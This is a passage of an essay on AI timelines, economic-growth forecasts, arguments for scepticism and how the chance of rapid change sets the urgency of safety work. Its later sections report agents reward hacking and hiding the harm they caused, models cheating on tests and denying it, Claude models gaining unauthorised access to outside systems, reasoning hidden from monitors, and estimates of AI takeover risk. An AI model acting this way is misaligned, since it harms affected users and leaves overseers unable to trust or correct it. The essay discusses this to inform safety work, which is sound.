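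Weak links also make some people richer. In the example with half the weight on each side, a tenfold increase in machine work would raise the share of income going to human work from 50% to 91% and more than triple pay for that work, because human work would be scarce relative to machine work. In Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, wages instead collapse while productivity soars, because people are no longer needed for any link.

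Jones adds that weak links can slow AI's benefits while speeding up its dangers, because breaking one link in a chain can do enormous damage even when strengthening one may achieve little. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might barely change GDP, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### What economists and AI experts expect

In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast US growth in general and in the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The figures below are median forecasts of average growth over the five years before each date. The number of people who answered the growth questions is in brackets.

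| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (47) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters (35) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public (261) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2050 are more informative, because growth between 2025 and 2029 would mostly come before the AI in the rapid scenario existed. By the late 2040s, the economy would have had almost two decades to adjust to it. Even then, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3%, far below the high estimates of 30%.

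These forecasts are surprisingly low given how the survey defined the scenario. AI counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today, which removes one common reason for slow adoption. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. That fall alone would lower growth by about half a percentage point a year, so they expected output per worker to grow faster than the headline figures suggest.

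The medians also don't show that some experts expect explosive growth. The survey's analysis of the full range of views capped growth at 10%, although some experts forecast well above that. The AI experts' combined range for the rapid scenario reached the cap in both 2030 and 2050. The experts may also be unrepresentative, because only 147 of the 4,866 people contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The organisers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but this can't correct for respondents being unusually interested in AI.

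The Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked a vaguer question, whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person over the next ten years. In the US panel, 46% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. European economists answered almost identically. An economist might take "substantially" to mean half a percentage point and an AI researcher might take it to mean ten, so agreeing is weak evidence of which estimate a respondent believes.

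Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. Cunningham has likewise argued that forecasters agree on most of the economics and differ about how capable AI will become. But the survey's organisers separated the two sources of disagreement and found that experts differed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive.

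Acemoglu's calculation differs from Davidson's largely because it assumes much weaker AI. But most economists asked to assume stronger AI still forecast growth closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Davidson's. They may have good reasons to expect lasting bottlenecks, or they may find it hard to forecast an economy unlike any they have studied. Several wrote that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. That is a strong reason for doubt, but it is weaker for AI that could replace workers, because no economy has had such AI.

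### What AI has done to output so far

The largest effect so far has come from building AI. US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this investment boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which such investment had stayed on its earlier trend.

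The effect is small mostly because the US buys so much of the equipment abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that, and imports don't add to US output. Higher interest rates also reduced other investment. The stock market boom made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP. In *What If?*, which describes his simulations, Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

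Other widely reported figures look much larger. Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology (reported in Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, 2025). Economists at the Fed estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 (reported by Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026).

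These numbers mostly don't measure how much AI could raise growth. Growth figures are annualised, so adding 0.73 percentage points for one quarter raises the level of GDP by only about 0.2%. Furman calculated his 2025 figure by simply removing the technology spending from the total, whereas his newer estimate allows for imports and for how the economy would otherwise have used the money and workers.

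None of this shows how useful AI is. Building data centres would add to GDP even if they turned out to be worthless. The long-run growth estimates are about productivity, and Furman describes the signs of a gain there as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but that most of the improvement seems to predate generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

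### Missing white-collar jobs

The US has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

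The researchers found that firms were hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. One might expect this from early automation, since a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled more easily than it can dismiss someone. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3% to 8% below its recent average, while that share hardly changed across the economy.

But the count measures a gap from a trend, and AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing suggests that those factors matter, because the decline began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could hardly have replaced many office workers.

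Studies that compare occupations give mixed results. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper describes a study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms that used it should have cut back most. Young office workers seem to have a harder time finding jobs, but nobody yet knows how much of that is due to AI.

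### Why small effects fit both views

By Acemoglu's estimate, AI will raise productivity by well under half a per cent after several years, so its effect in 2026 would be almost invisible. The high estimates also imply almost no visible effect for now, because they apply only once AI can replace workers across the economy, which it can't yet do.

Weak links also delay most of the gains until AI can do nearly all tasks. In the earlier formula, with unlimited machine work, output rises to 1/*w* times its original level. If AI moves from doing 5% of tasks to doing 10%, output rises by less than 6%. If it moves from 90% to 95%, output doubles. So if AI took over tasks at a steady pace, output would grow slowly for a long time and then very quickly. Jones's argument is a reason to expect slow growth now, but it also means that slow growth now is poor evidence about growth in the 2040s.

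One better test is how much of the economy's income goes to AI as it gets cheaper. If AI is a poor substitute for people, firms will soon have all the machine work they can use, and further price cuts will reduce what they spend on it. Computers followed roughly this pattern, spreading to almost every workplace while information technology's share of US output stayed small because prices fell so fast. If AI is a good substitute, spending on it should keep rising as the price falls, leaving a smaller share of income for wages.

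AI's share of income will rise for a while in either case, because more firms are starting to use AI. The test will work first in occupations where nearly everyone already uses it, most obviously programming. If software firms spend a growing share of their budgets on AI while its price collapses and programmers' pay falls, the high estimates will look more plausible. If spending levels off and the remaining programmers become more expensive, Jones will probably have been right, at least about software.

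## How much should general scepticism and the industry's interests count?

The economic record so far fits both slow and fast change, so people also use general arguments that don't require new data. Sceptics point out that predictions of sudden, vast change have nearly always failed, and that AI companies profit from making them. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport adds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence.

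The failed predictions are a good reason to start from a low probability. The profit motive should matter much less to anyone who relies on public measurements. Newport's objection counts mainly against the shortest timelines.

### Starting from a low probability

In 1014, with Vikings overrunning England, Archbishop Wulfstan of York preached that "this world is in haste, and it is nearing the end". *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) retells this as an early case of an elite obsessed with the apocalypse. Predictions about AI have a poor history too. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to bring general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that it failed to meet even its own goals.

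Dan Williams includes this kind of doubt in what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic doubts whether the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. Such events are very rare, so a claim that one is coming needs unusually strong evidence. The sceptic still accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, announce that progress is about to stop, or assume that human minds do something no machine could copy.

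Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a low initial probability. One converts the probability into odds, multiplies by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and converts back. For example, if AI will transform the world within ten years, one would almost certainly expect to see machines as capable as today's by now. Suppose the chance of seeing such machines would be one in ten if the claim were false. The evidence is then about ten times more likely if the claim is true.

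| Starting probability | After evidence 10 times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |

On the weaker evidence, someone who ignored history and started at 50% would reach 91%, while someone who started at 1% would reach only 9%, so the argument from history can greatly lower a probability.

A large multiplier for fast change is hard to justify, because Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also allows for extremely capable AI. If they are right, we should expect record-breaking models about equally whether change is fast or slow, so the multiplier is close to one. These models are much stronger evidence that machines can surpass people at intellectual work, because many people who doubted that didn't expect them.

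Williams thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual. None of the arguments he knows of is decisive, he says, so sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right about speed and scale too.

Being right about direction is a modest achievement, though. Researchers in the 1960s who promised human-level AI within twenty years were also right about direction, but ChatGPT appeared more than thirty years after their deadline, too late for a student who had planned a career around that date.

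Sceptics can also set the starting point too low by choosing the wrong comparison. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions contains only failures, however large the danger was. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of rapid growth, which people would survive to confirm. A claim with extraordinary consequences also isn't necessarily an extraordinary claim. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* reserves the term for claims that break a deep regularity in how the world works or contain a lot of unsupported detail. By that standard, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence arrives needs much more evidence than the claim that machines will eventually outthink people.

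### Karnofsky's longer view of growth

Explosive growth would break one familiar regularity, which is that the world economy grows by a few per cent a year. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that this regularity is only a couple of centuries old and can't last. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, starts from growth of 2% a year and continues it for 8,200 years:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

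The Milky Way contains at most about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and Karnofsky assumes that people couldn't travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. He also cites a similar calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he addresses some readers' objection that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. His original essay already grants that technology might somehow support several economies the size of today's world economy on each atom. But he thinks that would not be business as usual, because it would require changing human life far more than all of history has.

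Growth must eventually slow down, speed up until it hits a limit, or collapse. Karnofsky doubts that a gradual slowdown is the most likely of these, because growth has accelerated over thousands of years. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to that history, and it reached infinity this century. Karnofsky takes infinity to mean the fastest growth physically possible. Science shows a similar pattern. Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries begins four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour the recent past.

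The acceleration is hard to see in recent data. Karnofsky checked his 2% growth rate against US figures and found annual growth of 2.5% from 2000 to 2020, 2.2% from 2010 and 2.05% from 2015. All three periods end in July 2020, during the pandemic, which lowers the rate for the shortest period most. Still, the figures show no sign that growth was speeding up. Karnofsky also acknowledges a debate about whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve.

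The bigger weakness is timing. Some readers answered, in effect, "call me in a few thousand years". Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see history like an observer who is billions of years old, for whom today's growth has only just begun. This perspective helps show how unusual the present is, but it gives little idea of when this period of growth will end. If growth were equally likely to leave its usual path in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of that happening in the coming decade would be only 0.1%.

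The figure is higher if we assume that today is a random moment in the total lifetime of this period of growth. Growth at something like this pace has lasted about 200 years, so the chance that it ends within *t* years would be *t* / (200 + *t*), or about 5% for the next ten years.

Those two results are the lowest and highest starting points in the table, and both favour the believers because they also count endings by stagnation and collapse. Karnofsky's argument therefore leaves the sceptics with a low starting probability, but it undermines the assumption that 2% growth is the natural state of the world, which some people use to set the probability near zero.

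### Money and influence

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025) that AI companies gain from predicting superintelligence whether or not it comes. Investors may overlook a company's lack of steady profits if it says it is building humanity's last invention. By warning of the danger, the same company can present itself as the only responsible guardian and discourage democratic oversight. O'Sullivan adds that the usual forecast of five to 20 years is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge spending and far enough away to postpone accountability.

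The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument. Its example of how commercial the idea can be is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

These incentives should make people trust company statements less. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chief executive would announce that superintelligence is near if it were, and an 80% chance if it were not. A listener who thought the chance that it is near was 20% should raise it only to 22% after the announcement. If the same chances for a disinterested expert were 70% and 20%, the listener should go to 47%. The chief executive's motives are a reason to give the announcement little weight, but not to go below the original 20%.

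Much of the evidence about what AI can do doesn't depend on anyone's word. A computer can check a proof, and outside organisations run many of the benchmarks. Readers should be most sceptical of claims that only the companies can verify, such as those that rest on the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The record of executives' forecasts suggests that readers should more often assume a later date than dismiss the forecast.

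Commercial motives also can't explain where the idea came from. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before anyone was selling chatbots. Today some of its strongest believers want to shut down the industry's main project. In *The Problem*, an introduction published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in human extinction. They point out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority. Sutskever has a large stake in the industry, since he runs an AI company that was worth $30 billion by early 2025, but Hinton left Google in 2023 and could then criticise the industry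 freely.

Some insiders have given up their jobs over concerns about AI. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes him as insisting, "This is not a marketing stunt". Giving up such a job is a sacrifice, which makes it good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the belief is true.

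Duncan's essay, a hostile history of the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the community's taste for salvation stories should make the public wary of its alumni. One can reject parts of this and still discount the community's agreement, since a hundred people who learned the same arguments from the same friends provide much weaker evidence than a hundred who reached the conclusion separately. Agreement among early entrants into AI is also weaker evidence because of how they were selected.

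Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to sell it, because the warning makes governments more likely to restrict it. O'Sullivan complains that governments have focused on speculative future systems, but his examples include new duties for the companies. One is a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers of the most powerful models to share technical information with the government. When Anthropic employees said in September that AI could kill billions of people, Newport called it the "last straw" and began advocating intervention.

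Days later, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed, according to Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*. Leading companies might benefit from a slowdown that kept rivals from catching up, so self-interest could explain this too. But if self-interest would explain both racing ahead and asking to slow down, we can't learn much from either about whether the danger is real. Samrat X and Sharma sensibly point out that AI may be dangerous even if the bosses are trying to fool the public.

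Sceptics have motives too. May suggests in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that AI threatens the status of intellectuals by making their skills less valuable, so they use any criticism of it they can find. This should count little against the sceptics' arguments, just as the companies' profits should count little against the arguments of believers.

Much of O'Sullivan's essay concerns a separate complaint, that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He says his proposals for democratic control of AI don't depend on whether AGI arrives. A reader could support all of them while thinking superintelligence is five years away.

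### The missing plan for superintelligence

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that believers skip the most important step. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that simply making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies expect AI to solve the problem by improving itself. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch", which lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without dealing with technical details. (He doesn't blame money alone for the companies' behaviour. Conversations with people connected to them have increasingly convinced him that they believe in what they are doing.)

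Newport had made the objection more vividly in an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he imagines a scientist giving an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone thinks dinosaurs are coming back. Newport had just listened to an interview in which, he says, Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would kill everyone but never how anyone would build it. He suspects that ChatGPT led people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived to assume that it would.

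Many researchers shared his doubts about current methods. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher could give that answer and still expect somebody to find a better approach within ten years.

The earlier essay also relied on a claim that is now out of date. Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, and that nobody knew how to make AI capable of building cutting-edge systems. AI now completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. People can therefore now measure self-improvement, although the measurements don't yet show that it will lead to an explosion.

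The best reply to Newport came from Steven, a commenter on that essay who works on the safety of superintelligence but agrees that language models won't lead to it. He argues that human brains can do things far beyond language models, using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. Anyone who found those algorithms, he says, could run them faster and on a larger scale on computer chips, and would have a superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

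Steven thinks 20 years is plenty of time for new approaches to appear, given how much AI has changed since 2005. To make the dinosaur story fit AI better, he supposes that tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and that optimists expect success in five years and sceptics in 15. He thinks a talk about fences would then be reasonable.

Another commenter objected that a physical process can be extremely hard to copy. Mind reading should also be possible in principle, yet nobody seems close to it. This objection fairly limits Steven's argument, because the existence of brains shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not when machines will have it.

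The existence of brains also doesn't prove that anything much smarter can exist. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that there is no compelling reason for progress to level off just below human ability. He says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much better than it already was.

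Bensinger and colleagues support Alexander's view with the example of the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best. But a program can learn Go, like chess, by playing against itself, so Pinker's point about experiments remains a good reason to expect slower progress in fields such as medicine.

Newport's demand for a plan also suits cloning better than AI. Cloning a Tyrannosaurus faces a known obstacle, since DNA doesn't survive for 66 million years. But researchers didn't work out in advance how a language model would prove a theorem. They trained better models and then discovered what the models could do. A missing plan is therefore weaker evidence against a new ability in AI than in most kinds of engineering.

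The effect Newport's objection should have on a probability depends on the period the forecast covers. Suppose someone thinks current methods have a 50% chance of producing superintelligence within 20 years and that, if those methods fail, a new approach has a 20% chance of doing so in that time. The total is 60%. If Newport persuades this person to cut the 50% to 10%, the total falls to 28%.

The objection is stronger over five years, because there is much less time to find a replacement for current methods. If current methods have a 30% chance of succeeding and a new approach has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%. Cutting the 30% to 3% lowers that to 6%.

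### Why the probability doesn't fall to zero

These discounts overlap, so applying each in full would be a mistake. Past predictions of human-level AI failed partly because people were selling something, so anyone who starts with a low estimate because of those failures has already allowed for some salesmanship. Anyone who also believes Newport's objection because AI has disappointed before is counting some of the same history twice.

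Very low probabilities also require more confidence than people usually realise. A post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, considers someone who thinks there is only a one in a million chance of superintelligence in the next century. To be that reliable, they would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and get at most one wrong. Even a one in a thousand chance would require about 40 pages of predictions with no more than one mistake. Even superforecasters nearly ruled out the Olympiad gold medal that AI went on to win.

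Any argument for a tiny probability might contain an error. Suppose someone argues that the chance of transformation within ten years is 0.1%, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the argument is wrong, in which case their estimate would be 20%. Their overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

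## How should the chance of rapid change set the urgency of safety work?

People can expect AI to transform the world without thinking that safety work is urgent. Safety work is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It includes alignment, which means making AI pursue what people intend. This work is urgent only if serious harm is likely enough to matter, work done now would reduce it, and the same work done later would come too late. Large effects from AI don't guarantee any of these conditions. For example, someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but also expects its makers to control it easily, has no reason to hurry.

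The evidence for the first condition grew stronger in 2026, because leading companies still can't make their models behave reliably. The other two conditions hold for only some kinds of safety work. Shorter timelines therefore change which safety work is worth doing at least as much as how much people should do.

### How reliably do today's models behave?

On 1 December 2026 a security start-up launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI models' safety test results. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good result instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. For some of the agents, the table gives the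 share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top suggest that a company can train most of this behaviour away. But people use the other models too, and even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

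In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

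Alignment training is supposed to prevent this. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalization is more worrying than any particular cheating rate, because a company can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Lindsey's team also fears that it will become harder to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

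Cheating on a task is far less serious than causing a catastrophe, but the two may be connected. Anthropic researchers found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). However, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, rates most current models as pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the considered values of one older Claude model and those of a typical person, he would probably pick Claude's, but he remains very worried about future models.

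Even a low probability of catastrophe can justify action. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify carrying on as usual. The same is true of a 5% chance, if there is something useful to do about it.

### Christiano's warning

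Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later led safety work at a US government institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. That November, he opened his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them, just as one person could not stop the US military. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip".

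In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

These figures combine a forecast about speed with a forecast about harm. Assuming that only a superintelligence could take over, they imply that one arriving in the next year would have at least a 30% chance of doing so. Someone who shared Christiano's timeline but put that chance at 3% would get a takeover risk of only 1% for the year. Critics of his warning can therefore dispute either forecast.

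Christiano's estimate of speed is partly a reading of public evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results AI had recently produced and METR's assessment of Anthropic. A reader who has already counted that evidence shouldn't count it again because Christiano finds it alarming. His judgement about harm adds more, since he has worked on controlling AI for years. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

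Christiano mainly asked that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He worries that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen its work could race ahead. He admits that few people share this view.

### Could the work wait?

Suppose a team can do a piece of safety work now or in two years. The chance that dangerous AI arrives in between is *p*, and if it does, the later work would come too late to help. Waiting is better only if the later work, if it comes in time, would achieve more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much as doing it now. That is more than 1.25 times as much at *p* = 20% and more than twice as much at 50%.

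A team that spends the next two years on a well-defined safety problem may find that AI could have solved it in a few days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that tried to fix ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and then looked for improvements. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, came up with less effective methods.

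But these problems already had benchmarks to show whether a method worked. When people have to judge the research themselves, they may miss an AI's mistakes or its attempts to mislead them. Christiano thinks that better grading and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. As Patel summarises it, the hope is that AI will solve the problem itself during an intelligence explosion. In that case, people would have to work out before the explosion which AI they could trust with the job.

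Other work takes a long time however many people do it. Ord's earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives the example of a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Research that needs many steps in sequence is similar. Security is a more immediate case. Christiano expects AI companies to need at least months, and possibly six to 12, to secure their work. A company that waited six months to begin would finish about a year from now at the earliest, and on his figures there is a one in three chance that superintelligence would be here by then.

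Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from weaker AI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues argue that many alignment problems won't appear until AI is already dangerous, so people would have to solve them on the first attempt. Others expect a few years in which AI roughly matches human experts but can't take over. During that time, people could study its failures and give it safety research to do. If they are right, much of the best safety work will only become possible then, and the most useful work now may be preparing for it.

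### What Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on

On the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), released on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%. They disagreed mainly about whether software improvements alone would cause an explosion in AI progress. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to make this likely within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

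Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for governments and companies to need a sensible plan, and that nobody has one. Both also thought the US should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a treaty.

They still disagreed about pausing AI development, which Erdil considers premature. One reason, given in the podcast's subtitle, is that people "still won't understand what's at stake". They also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and whether it is reassuring that today's models mostly seem nice. That disagreement is about harm and would remain even if they agreed on a date.

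A simple calculation shows how people with different timelines can support the same plan but disagree about a pause. Suppose a measure brings a benefit *B* if such AI comes soon, and costs *C* if it doesn't. The measure is worth taking if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At *p* = 20%, this is true as long as the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit. At 50%, the cost can be almost as large as the benefit. Writing a serious plan costs very little compared with what it might save, so it passes at either probability. A long pause would be expensive if advanced AI turned out to be decades away, so it might pass at 50% and fail at 20%. Erdil may have other reasons for opposing a pause, but his timeline alone could justify treating it differently from a plan.

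### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a safety group has to choose between two projects. The quick one might be a detailed plan for using existing safety methods. It cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if AI better than any expert arrives before 2029, but by only 0.2 points if it arrives later, because much of the plan will be out of date. The slow project might be to train students and build a new research field. It achieves nothing before 2029, but cuts the risk by 2 points if the AI arrives later. These numbers are invented.

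If *p* is the chance of such AI before 2029, the expected reductions in risk are:

Quick: 1 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

Slow: 0 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)

| Chance before 2029 | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 points | 1.60 points |
| 50% | 0.60 points | 1.00 points |
| 64% | 0.71 points | 0.72 points |
| 80% | 0.84 points | 0.40 points |

The quick project is better only if *p* is above about 64%. At Erdil's 20%, the slow project is more than four times as good. At Kokotajlo's "over 50%", either project could be better. Someone can therefore think superhuman AI will probably arrive within about two years and still be right to work on something that will take longer.

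The threshold depends heavily on the invented values. If the slow project cut the risk by only 1 point when there was more time, the quick one would be the better choice above 44%. If the quick project kept most of its value in the later case and cut the risk by 0.8 points, the threshold would be 55%. A group deciding whether its timeline should change its plans therefore needs to estimate how useful each project would be at different dates, as well as how likely those dates are.

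The table also shows that a shorter timeline can make safety work less valuable. Raising the chance of rapid change from 20% to 50% reduces the value of the slow project from 1.6 points to 1.0, though it is still the better choice. A shorter timeline makes safety work more valuable only for people who can do something that would help in time.

A larger organisation can split its money between the projects. Suppose half the money gets 70% of a project's benefit, because the most useful parts come first. If *p* is 50%, an equal split cuts the risk by 0.7 × (0.6 + 1.0), or 1.12 points, which is more than either project alone. With these values, an equal split is better than funding only one project for any *p* between about 40% and 82%, so people who disagree about timelines within that range could support the same budget.

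Some research teams have already changed their work in this way. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Shorter timelines may not be the only reason, because models already misbehave in ways that need investigating. But if many teams make this change, some researchers should still work on the longer-term problems in case there is time to solve them.

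### Acting as if time is short

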